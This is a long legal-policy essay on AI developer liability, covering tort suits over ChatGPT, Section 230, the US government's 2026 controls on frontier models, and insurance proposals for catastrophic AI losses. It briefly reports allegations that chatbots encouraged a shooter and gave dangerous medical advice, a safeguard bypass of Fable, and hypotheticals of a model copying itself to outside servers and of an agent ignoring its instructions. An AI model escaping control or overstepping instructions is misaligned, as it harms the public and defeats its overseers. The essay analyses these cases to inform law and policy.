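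The factual-information argument is strong but limited. Anyone can find out when a student union is crowded, and a librarian who answered that question would not be liable for a later shooting. If developers were liable for true answers, they would make their systems refuse many ordinary questions about guns, chemicals and crowds. But the librarian's position would be different if she had just discussed with the same visitor how much publicity shootings receive. The plaintiffs can argue that a system that keeps track of a conversation should be judged on all of it. The factual-information argument also does not answer Joshi's claim that ChatGPT encouraged Ikner, because encouragement is not factual information.

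### The First Amendment

The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, and the Supreme Court held in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) that it also limits damages in private lawsuits. Character Technologies relied on the First Amendment in *Garcia*, comparing the case with failed suits over music, films, television and video games. In one, *Wilson v. Midway Games* (D. Conn. 2002), a mother claimed that *Mortal Kombat* had inspired a player to stab her son. The court dismissed her product claim because the alleged harm came from the game's expressive ideas.

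A developer can assert its own right to speak or its users' right to receive information. To assert its own right, it must show that a model's words express something the company chose to say. The users' right is easier to defend, because readers lose something when a court suppresses a text, whoever or whatever wrote it. Conway let Character Technologies assert its users' right but did not decide whether the model's output was speech. Civil-liberties groups then filed briefs supporting the speech argument, including FIRE, in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), and EFF and CDT (2025).

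Plaintiffs usually answer that they are suing over conduct, not speech. Meta argued that choosing which posts to show people is protected expression, but Epstein Becker Green reports that Judge Kuhl refused to dismiss the social-media claims on that basis. She let a jury treat the design of the algorithms as the company's own conduct. Conduct is harder to separate from speech in the case of a chatbot. Joshi's best example of conduct is her allegation that ChatGPT had no proper means of referring a dangerous conversation to a human reviewer. OpenAI could add one without changing ChatGPT's responses, though users would lose some privacy.

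Even if a chatbot's output is speech, the First Amendment may not protect it. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (4th Cir. 1997), a contract killer had followed a manual called *Hit Man*, and the court let the victims' relatives sue the manual's publisher for aiding the murders. This is probably the most useful precedent for the Florida plaintiffs, but the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended criminals to use the book. OpenAI has made no such concession, and it is unclear how a plaintiff could prove that a company intended an answer that none of its employees saw.

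The plaintiffs sometimes use the language of speech themselves. The *Elizabeth Mall complaint* (2026) opens with a remark by Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier: "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder." A person who talks someone into a shooting does so through speech, so the comparison fits badly with the complaint's description of ChatGPT as a product.

Some plaintiffs want an AI system's output to count as speech, because a defamation claim requires a false statement that damages someone's reputation. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google after its Bard chatbot allegedly produced false accusations of sexual assault and linked him to a white supremacist. On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court let the suit proceed, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).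 Adams acknowledged that the case might raise new questions about AI but held that ordinary defamation precedents governed its early stages, so she did not need to classify Bard as a product.

### Section 230

Unlike the First Amendment, which can protect a company's own words, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects an online company that carries someone else's. It bars courts from treating such a company as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". Reason explains that if a user defames someone on Facebook, the user is responsible, not Meta. Section 230 is a 1996 statute, so Congress can narrow or repeal it.

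Section 230 fits chatbots poorly because the developer's own model writes the answer. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A developer therefore has to show that it did not help create the answer, which is hard when it trained the model that wrote the text. Joshi expected OpenAI to raise Section 230 and made this argument in her complaint.

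Developers can argue that a model only recombines other people's text at a user's request. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, draws on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court refused to hold Twitter liable for an algorithm that recommended terrorist content, and compares such an algorithm to a pipe that carries whatever users put into it. But the Court decided *Taamneh* under an anti-terrorism law, without applying Section 230, and Twitter's users had written the posts. *Defamation by chatbot*, in the Daily Journal, cites the law professor Eugene Volokh's reply to the recombination argument, which is that people also build their sentences from words they have met before and can still be sued for defamation. The developers' argument is more plausible when a chatbot accurately repeats an existing source than when it invents an accusation.

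The two speech defenses also conflict. If a developer tells a court that an answer is its own protected expression, the plaintiff can use that statement against it when it argues under Section 230 that the words came from someone else. The developer can avoid this conflict by relying only on its users' right to receive information. According to Rinkerman, Character Technologies based its core arguments in *Garcia* on the First Amendment and state law, not Section 230.

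In October 2025 the privacy lawyer Collin Walke told Fortune (2025) that courts would keep extending Section 230 as far as possible to protect platforms. Several rulings since then have gone the other way. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, compares two March 2026 decisions about Facebook. In *Bouck*, the court rejected the Section 230 defense because Facebook's generative AI had allegedly contributed to the text of advertisements. In *Suddeth*, the court accepted the defense because the plaintiffs complained about how an algorithm amplified content. A chatbot that composes a whole answer is further from Section 230's protection than an AI tool that improves an advertiser's draft.

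*Bouck* is still weak precedent. The court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, and its decision does not bind other courts, as Baran, Kim and Halberstadter point out. In June the same court dismissed the case, this time holding that federal securities law displaced the state claims. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply the statute at the motion-to-dismiss stage, and the earlier *Bouck* ruling fits that trend. In Germany, which has no Section 230, the Regional Court of Munich ruled that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, are Google's own content, and it issued a temporary injunction. Techdirt reports that the summaries had falsely tied two publishers to scams, making connections that none of the linked sources contained.

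Section 230 is valuable to companies largely because it can end a suit before the expensive exchange of documents and testimony. Courts disagree about how far it guarantees this. Massachusetts's highest court let Meta appeal immediately after a judge refused to dismiss the state's claims, though Meta lost the appeal (*Appendix to Extension Application*, 2026). Techdirt reports that in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Section 230 is a defense against liability, not an immunity from being sued. A developer in those states can still raise Section 230 in a motion to dismiss, but if the judge denies the motion, the developer will probably have to wait until the end of the case to appeal.

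### What a service provider still owes

If a court decides that ChatGPT is a service, OpenAI can still be sued for negligence, and what counts as reasonable care depends on the work. A surgeon, for example, has to meet the standard of competent surgeons, whatever her intentions. Epstein Becker Green considers the service approach more favorable to defendants but warns that a tool that does a profession's work may carry some of that profession's liabilities.

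In *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI*, filed in federal court in Illinois on March 4, 2026, the insurer tries to apply this idea to legal work. It alleges that a person without a lawyer used ChatGPT to conduct litigation, and that ChatGPT thereby abused the court process, interfered with a contract and practiced law without a license. Its lawyers note that ChatGPT passed the Uniform Bar Examination with a score of 297 but that no jurisdiction has admitted it to practice. An ordinary malpractice claim would be difficult because lawyers generally owe their duty of care to their own clients, and the insurer was not the person ChatGPT advised.

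The medical suits come from users or their families. In October 2026 the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in a California court. They allege that ChatGPT in effect practiced medicine without a license when it designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that kept their daughter alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. A Florida pastor alleges in another suit that ChatGPT mixed inaccurate medical advice with spiritual guidance, leading him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. No court has tested the allegations in either case.

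In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a woman became paralyzed after treatment by a chiropractor who had no license to practice medicine. New York's highest court held that the lack of a license was not itself evidence of negligence. But because he had offered to treat her, he had to meet the standard of care of those who lawfully gave such treatment. By this reasoning, the epilepsy case should depend less on whether ChatGPT "practiced medicine" than on whether a competent doctor might have given the same schedule.

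OpenAI can reply that it never offered anyone treatment, and courts have given it some support in disputes about confidentiality. In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (February 2026), a federal magistrate judge in Michigan called generative AI programs "tools, not persons". On the same day, in *United States v. Heppner*, a New York judge denied attorney-client privilege to memos that a criminal defendant had written with Claude, partly because no legal relationship existed. These rulings suggest that judges will hesitate to treat a chatbot as a professional, but they concern who may see a document, and a company can owe a duty of care without being anyone's lawyer. *Winter* also leaves some room for the theory, because the court distinguished ordinary authors from people who had specially undertaken responsibility for what they told others.

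The professional standard could expose developers to more liability than they expect when they call their systems services. In an ordinary negligence case, the jury decides whether OpenAI trained and tested its model carefully. If the jury instead compares the medication schedule with a competent neurologist's advice, a careful developer could lose because of one bad answer. That would be close to the strict liability that developers hope to avoid by arguing that their systems are not products.

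Some professionals also have duties to people who are not their clients. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. OpenAI rejects the comparison in the suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where the attacker killed eight people in February 2026. On December 7 it asked federal courts to dismiss the suits, arguing that it does not have a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). It also said that ChatGPT had refused the attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those figures suggest that some safeguards worked, but they also let the families ask why so many refusals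 did not lead OpenAI to call the police.

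## The case for treating frontier developers as national-security actors

A court treats an AI developer as an ordinary business with customers whether it calls a chatbot a product or a service. But the models behind consumer chatbots can also find weaknesses in a bank's software or help an army choose targets. Defense officials and their allies argue that a company that controls such a capability owes the state more than a carmaker does.

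### Military need and political control

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that can find and exploit hidden flaws in the software that runs banks and power grids. The company at first gave it only to selected firms so that they could patch their systems. Elly Rostoum, a security policy researcher at the Washington think tank CEPA, describes how governments reacted. The governor of the Bank of England pressed for access, and the head of Germany's information security office expected a "paradigm change in the nature of cyber threats". The US National Security Agency reportedly began using the model.

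Intelligence agencies want such models for more than hacking. In another essay for CEPA, Rostoum imagines a linguist who understands all 22 Arabic dialects. An agency would save someone so rare for its most important targets, whereas a model can process every dialect at once, so the agency can listen to as much as its computing power allows. Models can also combine intercepted messages, public reports and battlefield data to recommend targets.

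The American military quickly came to depend on Claude, which in February 2026 was the only AI model it used for its most sensitive work, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). Anthropic was then refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement. A defense official told Axios that talks continued only because "we need them and we need them now". The dispute led to the supply-chain risk designation in March. A federal judge rejected the Pentagon's measures in August, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The appeals panel later upheld a separate designation.

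Troops kept using Claude in operations against Iran even after the designation. In a hearing exchange published by Senator Kelly's office, Under Secretary Emil Michael had to explain why the Pentagon would let troops at war use a product it considered open to sabotage. He said the department had frozen the code and stopped accepting updates from Anthropic. Those steps reduce the risk of a hostile update, but the decision to keep using the model suggests how much the military needed it.

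A capability this useful is also a target for theft. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, has accused Beijing of "industrial scale" campaigns to copy American models, Rostoum reports. One technique is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Anthropic has often warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek do this. The developers have therefore supplied some of the best evidence for treating access to their models as a security matter.

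The rest of the argument is about democracy. Michael, who is also the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said he would not let a company "dictate a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). Voters can remove officials who misuse a weapon, but Anthropic's chief executive is unelected. Michael accepts that military AI needs guardrails, but told DefenseScoop that they should suit the military's own lawful uses.

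This argument is persuasive against a supplier that might cut off its system during an operation, but less so against one that states its limits before the sale, because officials can then buy elsewhere. Rostoum notes that Google, OpenAI and xAI have agreed to let the Pentagon use their models in classified settings for any lawful purpose. Michael's appeal to Congress is also awkward for the administration, because Congress had not required AI companies to accept every lawful military use, and a few months later the administration restricted two commercial models without asking Congress for a new law.

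### Supplier, technology holder or public institution

People who describe frontier developers as national-security actors mean different things. The most modest version of the claim treats the developer as a defense supplier. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to President Trump, filed a brief supporting the Pentagon against Anthropic. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), one of its lawyers, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But Thayer argues that a company cannot expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". In this version, the developer's obligations come from its decision to sell. If it proves unreliable, the natural remedy is for the Pentagon to stop buying from it, and its consumer business is not at issue.

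Export-control officials regard the developer as the holder of a controlled technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares advanced models with sensors, lasers and avionics, which have both civilian and military uses. Governments coordinate their export restrictions on such items through an international agreement, the Wassenaar Arrangement. Under this view, a developer with no defense contracts could still need permission before letting a foreigner use its model.

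AFPI also makes a broader argument that comes close to treating a developer as a quasi-public institution. In *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, O'Neill (2026) argues that AI companies present themselves as foundations of the country's economy and military strength, so they should accept the responsibilities of that position. O'Neill complains that Anthropic instead wants special standing "right up until American power asks something of it". Rostoum opposes the designation but agrees that the companies' position is unusual. Governments need these companies' products and cannot easily replace them, which gives an AI company more leverage than an ordinary defense contractor has.

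The quasi-public version is the hardest to limit in scope. If a developer has duties to the public because the country depends on it, those duties might well include compensating members of the public it injures. O'Neill applies the idea only to military use and ties it to a company's choice to enter defense work.

### Testing agreements and the June executive order

The government's first step in this direction in 2026 was cooperative. On May 5 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests AI models, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, similar to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent agency, NIST, developers let CAISI examine models before release. They often remove or weaken the safeguards first so that evaluators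 can see what the underlying model can do. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and the agreements allow for testing in classified settings. NIST referred to "voluntary product improvements" and did not mention any power to stop a release.

A June executive order brought the intelligence agencies into the process. Some technology leaders had fought an earlier draft. According to Lawfare, one worry was that voluntary review would turn into licensing. The White House canceled a signing ceremony hours before it was due to start, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, its former AI czar, and others. The version Trump signed twelve days later, on June 2, cut the government's early-access period from 90 days to 30.

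The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* tells agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The NSA's director then decides which models are advanced enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". The developers and the government select these partners together, and they might include companies that run critical infrastructure. The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, and the public may have to wait longer.

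The order also provides that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* accepted this disclaimer and concluded that the administration had little interest in regulating the industry. The Congressional Research Service warned that the voluntary design could leave gaps, because a major developer might decline to take part or the review might be too short to find a risk.

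On June 5, Trump signed a separate memorandum directing national-security agencies to work with industry to give their staff broad access to the most advanced models. The government was thus preparing to inspect these models as possible threats while trying to expand its own use of them.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on its own staff. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

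The two sides disagree about what prompted the letter. Sacks said a partner trusted by both, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made it possible to operate a cyberweapon. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company said this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Three days after the letter, Rozenshtein still found the facts murky.

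Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a license for a certain kind of export. The department had previously sent such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Rozenshtein, this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Export law can apply even inside the United States, because giving controlled technology to a foreigner there counts as exporting it to that person's home country (a "deemed export").

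It is harder to determine what Anthropic was exporting. A model's weights are the technology itself, but a Canadian who uses Fable in a browser receives only answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay points out that Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. In 2016 Commerce also explained that merely potential access to a technology is not a "release" of it, and a deemed export requires a release. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted whether existing law covered it.

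Commerce could reply that distillation makes access nearly as good as possession. The essay counters that, for ordinary software, the rules do not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though programmers can sometimes work backward from the program to its source code.

The letter was also oddly broad, covering every foreign national even though the rule it cited concerns military-intelligence users from a set of countries that includes China and Russia. Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed to build a cyberweapon. That might justify blocking those answers, but banning all foreign use would require proof that Anthropic's filters could not block them.

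No court had tested these arguments when the dispute ended. On June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that a license was "no longer required", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had added more safeguards, and it began restoring access the next day, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was not immediately clear which changes had persuaded officials. The startup Legion LegalTech had sued the government over the earlier letter in late June, Lawfare reports, but the government may argue there is now nothing left to decide.

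### GPT-5.6 and the licensing argument

While Anthropic's models were still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers at the government's request. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI shared the names of proposed customers, the government gave feedback, and only approved customers got the model at first. OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary but said such a process should not become "the long-term default", partly because it keeps the best tools from users. OpenAI also reported that the strongest version of the model had not reached its "critical" level of cyber risk. In tests on Firefox and Chrome, the model found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one.

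On July 8, the government reportedly cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. The approval looked like part of a licensing system to Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. The center published Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* in August. It argues that no single measure amounts to licensing, but that together the measures let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may use it. The letter to Anthropic is central to the argument because it showed other developers what might follow if they refused a request. OpenAI agreed to its limited release two weeks after the letter. In *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) also calls the licensing system "de facto" and notes that the administration had still not released the framework that the June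 order called for.

Others share Conner's view, including some who don't usually oppose the administration. Dean Ball, a former Trump AI adviser, called the system an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post by the Foundation for American Innovation, described the voluntary testing program as involuntary licensing in practice, and its author said the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 had proved this right.

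The disclaimer in the June order does not fully answer Conner's claim. It applies only to one section, and Commerce based its letter to Anthropic on export law. Just Security adds that the president could not have created a general permit requirement without a statute. But Conner's claim is about how companies behave, and a company that could otherwise lose its main product overnight may seek approval that no law requires.

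The evidence for the claim is still thin, because it comes mostly from two episodes and Conner infers OpenAI's motive largely from the timing. OpenAI may have cooperated because it also worried about misuse, or because it wanted influence over the framework. An ordinary licensing law would make it illegal to release a model without approval. Nobody has shown that OpenAI would have broken any law by doing so, although Commerce might have sent it a letter too.

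### Secrecy, favoritism and legal authority

The secrecy of these measures troubles even people who accept their aims. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) grants that few people would object to protecting federal computers or prosecuting cybercriminals. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) criticizes the unpublished framework that followed. Officials have good reason to keep some details secret, since a public test of hacking skills could help hackers, but that risk does not explain why they cannot publish who makes the decision, what standard applies and how a developer can appeal.

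Secrecy also makes it hard to rule out favoritism. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June letter, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* raised the question of why Commerce had singled out Anthropic. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that the administration might be using the law to hurt a company it disliked. Conner also worries about elections, and imagines officials secretly giving only one political party early access to a new model.

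The administration's defenders can argue that hostility to Anthropic cannot be the whole explanation if the government asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 only two weeks later. Sacks also presented the letter as a last resort after Anthropic refused a request, whereas OpenAI agreed to one. This is a fair reply, but without a published standard, outsiders cannot check whether the two models posed similar risks or whether officials made similar requests.

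The critics concede some points on legal authority. Rozenshtein considers the export-law theory at least plausible. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process based on technical facts. Thayer, on the other side, agrees that invoking national security should not end judicial review. The remaining dispute is largely about who sets the standard for blocking a model and what evidence the government must show.

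### Injuries outside the national-security measures

None of this has much to do with most of the people now suing AI developers. The June order calls for a test of hacking skills. A model could do badly on that test and still flatter a delusional user or give a patient a dangerous schedule for reducing medication. Supporters of the national-security view can reply that they never meant to replace consumer law, and that the special status only needs to cover a model's dangerous capabilities. That is reasonable, but it leaves the families' suits to ordinary tort law.

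Even if the kind of injury the government fears occurred, the question of who should pay would remain open. Suppose a criminal gets around a model's safeguards and uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. CAISI may have tested the model, but NIST's announcement of the testing agreements does not mention compensation. The June order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government "or any other person", so the patient's family could not sue under it merely because the developer had skipped the voluntary review. The order also does not protect a developer that took part in the review from the family's suit.

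Export controls would not help the family either. They determine who may receive a technology, and a company that violates them pays penalties to the government. If the criminal had used GPT-5.6 during its limited release, the list of approved customers might help investigators trace the attack, but the family would still need a legal claim against someone.

The family would probably have to rely on state tort law, where the national-security measures could still matter as evidence. The developer could tell the jury that it had let government experts test the model and had followed their advice. The family could ask whether those experts had warned the developer about the same weakness. American courts generally treat compliance with a safety regulation as evidence of care but not as conclusive proof, and a voluntary test should count for no more. A developer that had built the model to military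 specifications might also raise the government contractor defense. In either case, the family could struggle to learn what the testers had found, because some of the results may be classified.

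## The case for a special liability regime for catastrophic losses

Some scholars think that neither product law nor national-security control can deal with the largest losses an AI system might cause. One of them is Cristian Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives the example of a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The victims would have trouble using product law because the developer had not yet sold the model. Market pressure would not protect them either, because people who aren't customers can't take their business elsewhere. Officials might have tested or restricted the model beforehand, but those powers do not pay for the damage.

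### A developer that cannot pay

Tort law deters carelessness by making the careless party pay, but nobody can pay more than they have. Suppose a planned model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected cost is $1 billion, so precautions that removed the risk would be worth up to $1 billion to society. But a developer worth $10 billion can lose only $10 billion. Its own expected cost is $10 million, and its shareholders would lose money if it spent more than that on prevention, so it spends too little on safety. Even a developer worth $500 billion would bear only half of the expected cost.

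Economists call such a defendant "judgment-proof". Trout reports strong evidence of the problem from studies of environmental damage, and cites Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of drilling companies as evidence that compulsory insurance can help. A small effect partly offsets the problem. If an accident would bankrupt a company, some of the money it spends on precautions would otherwise have gone to victims, so a dollar of safety costs the company slightly less than a dollar. If the chance of an accident is 1 in 1,000, the difference is a tenth of a cent per dollar.

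The calculation also assumes that the developer knows how likely a catastrophe is. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, suggests that the most successful developers will probably be those that most underestimate the danger. Such a developer would spend too little on safety even if it could pay for all the harm it caused.

Anthropic told investors in its IPO filing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The company also disclosed that its insurance had not fully covered its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which is 0.15% of a $1 trillion loss.

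### The nuclear model

Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s, when utilities were unwilling to build reactors if one accident could ruin them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 channels the cost of an accident to the plant's operator, requires the operator to carry insurance, makes the rest of the industry share any further losses, and caps the total. The operator's coverage pays the victims even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident.

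The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* lists the current amounts. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the pool share the excess, up to a limit of $158,026,000 per reactor set in federal regulations (eCFR). That would raise up to about $15 billion. If a court finds that claims may exceed both layers, a 5 percent surcharge can bring the total to more than $16 billion.

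Reactor owners would pay most of this money only after an accident, at no more than $24,714,000 per reactor in any year, so collecting it could take more than six years. The Congressional Research Service (2025) warns that this annual limit, which protects the owners' finances, could slow payments to the public.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes the government as a third layer above the other two, but the government's actual commitment is weaker than that. Congress must decide whether victims need more help, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the act does not specify where the money would come from.

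Claims from an American nuclear accident have never exceeded the first layer of insurance. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost the insurers about $71 million in claims and litigation, and they quickly advanced living expenses to families who had evacuated. The system handled that modest accident well but has never been tested by a huge one. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues also point out in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that a cap on liability does not limit the harm an accident can cause.

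Two features of nuclear power would be hard to reproduce for AI. The nuclear pool raises its $15 billion from the owners of 95 reactors, so each owner's share is bearable, but five frontier developers would have to pay $3 billion each to raise the same amount. A release of radiation is also fairly easy to identify, whereas *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) anticipates disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" for insurance purposes. If hackers use a model to help them shut down a power grid, for example, the insurer might argue that the hackers caused the loss and the model only saved them time.

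### Strict, limited and exclusive liability

Trout's 2024 proposal adapts the nuclear model to frontier developers. It covers only "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Lawmakers might define them by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as critical infrastructure). Ordinary tort law would still cover a chatbot that gives one patient bad advice.

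For these events the developer would be strictly liable and would lose most of its defenses, though it could still argue that a claimant had wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit it. Trout chooses the developer because it can usually prevent such an accident at the lowest cost, especially when a model acts with little human direction. Liability would also be exclusive, so victims could sue the developer but not the cloud company that hosted the model or the business that used it. This would reduce litigation and allow insurers to offer more cover, because they would not face claims against several customers over one event.

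The developer would have to carry insurance up to a cap well above what it could pay itself. Trout doubts that a cap much higher than about $200 billion would make developers any more careful. In the earlier example, a fair premium for $200 billion of cover would be $200 million, or twenty times what the $10 billion developer would otherwise expect to lose. The developer would have to pay the premium whether or not an accident happened, but could lower it by making its model safer. It would still bear only a fifth of the expected cost.

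Developers would struggle to find anyone to sell them that much insurance. Trout and colleagues estimate that even losses in the low tens of billions would strain the private market. They suggest filling the gap with a mutual (a nonprofit insurer owned by the companies it covers) and using government money for losses beyond what the mutual could cover. They also consider catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose some or all of their principal if a specified disaster occurs. These bonds supply only about 0.5 percent of cover in the cyber market, so they could probably provide only a small part of what AI developers would need.

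### When insurers make their customers safer

Insurance can make people less careful because someone else pays for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers counteract it by charging risky customers more, inspecting them, or leaving them with part of the loss. Sometimes they also work to reduce the underlying risk. American property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment that might start fires, and car insurers later paid for crash research.

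Trout does not expect this to happen automatically. An insurer that pays for safety research also helps its competitors, and one that imposes strict rules may lose customers to a more lenient rival. Critics such as Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz have described insurers that underpriced risks to win business or encouraged customers to hide information. Trout therefore rejects a broad requirement to buy ordinary AI insurance. The 2025 proposal would instead require only a few major developers to buy catastrophe cover from one specialized insurer, preferably a mutual. A pure captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures, would not qualify because the developer would still bear the risk.

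The model again comes from the nuclear industry. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by power companies, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute passed them to the utility's board and the regulator, which led to the dismissal of the chief executive and chief operating officer. But AI developers compete for the same customers, whereas power companies have traditionally served separate regions. Developers would therefore have more reason to hide problems from each other, and perhaps to use a shared safety body against a rival.

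Insurers are also least useful against deliberate misuse, so the specialized insurer would do more good against accidents. Trout writes that insurers "will never replace the police", and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* concedes that they struggle to control or price crime. Deliberate misuse makes up a good part of what national-security officials fear, including terrorists who use a model to make a weapon.

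### Punitive damages for near misses

Some losses are too large for any insurer or government to cover. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, is particularly concerned with human extinction, after which nobody could sue. He proposes adding punitive damages in smaller cases when the harm is correlated with an uninsurable risk, according to Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024).

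Suppose an AI agent ignores its instructions and causes a $10 million loss at a bank, and a court finds that the same failure had a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected cost of that disaster was $100 million. Under Weil's approach, the court could add that $100 million to the $10 million in compensation, so the developer would pay for the risk while it still had the money.

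Trout has four objections to using punitive damages this way. Courts have never done it, and it might violate the constitutional right to due process. Small accidents that reliably signal larger ones may be hard to find. Juries would estimate the probabilities inconsistently and with poor information. Finally, developers would learn little from such an award about what to fix, so they might prefer to spend the money on better lawyers.

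The objection about warning signs seems to me the most serious in practice, because Weil's system collects nothing if the first accident is the catastrophe. The system's advantage is that it reaches risks far above any cap an insurer would accept. Estimating the probabilities is difficult, but Trout's insurers would have to make the same kind of estimate before setting a premium.

Insurers are moving away from Weil's position. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reports that the industry filing that introduced standard exclusions for generative AI also contained a new exclusion for punitive damages. If developers' insurers adopted it, developers would have to pay such damages themselves, which might increase deterrence, but only up to the limit of their assets. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, to which Weil and Trout both contributed, records their disagreement, noting that limiting or barring punitive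 damages would make AI liability easier to insure and that Weil wants to expand them.

### Wider duties of care

Kierans and colleagues put more weight on what developers do before an accident. They want the duty of care to begin during development, since a model can escape or be stolen before its release, and they want developers to document how they manage such risks. They cite research that blames Japanese nuclear governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster for the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, which let safety problems persist despite formal compliance. An AI developer would have to record the risks it chose to accept and its reasons, and a federal body might certify its practices.

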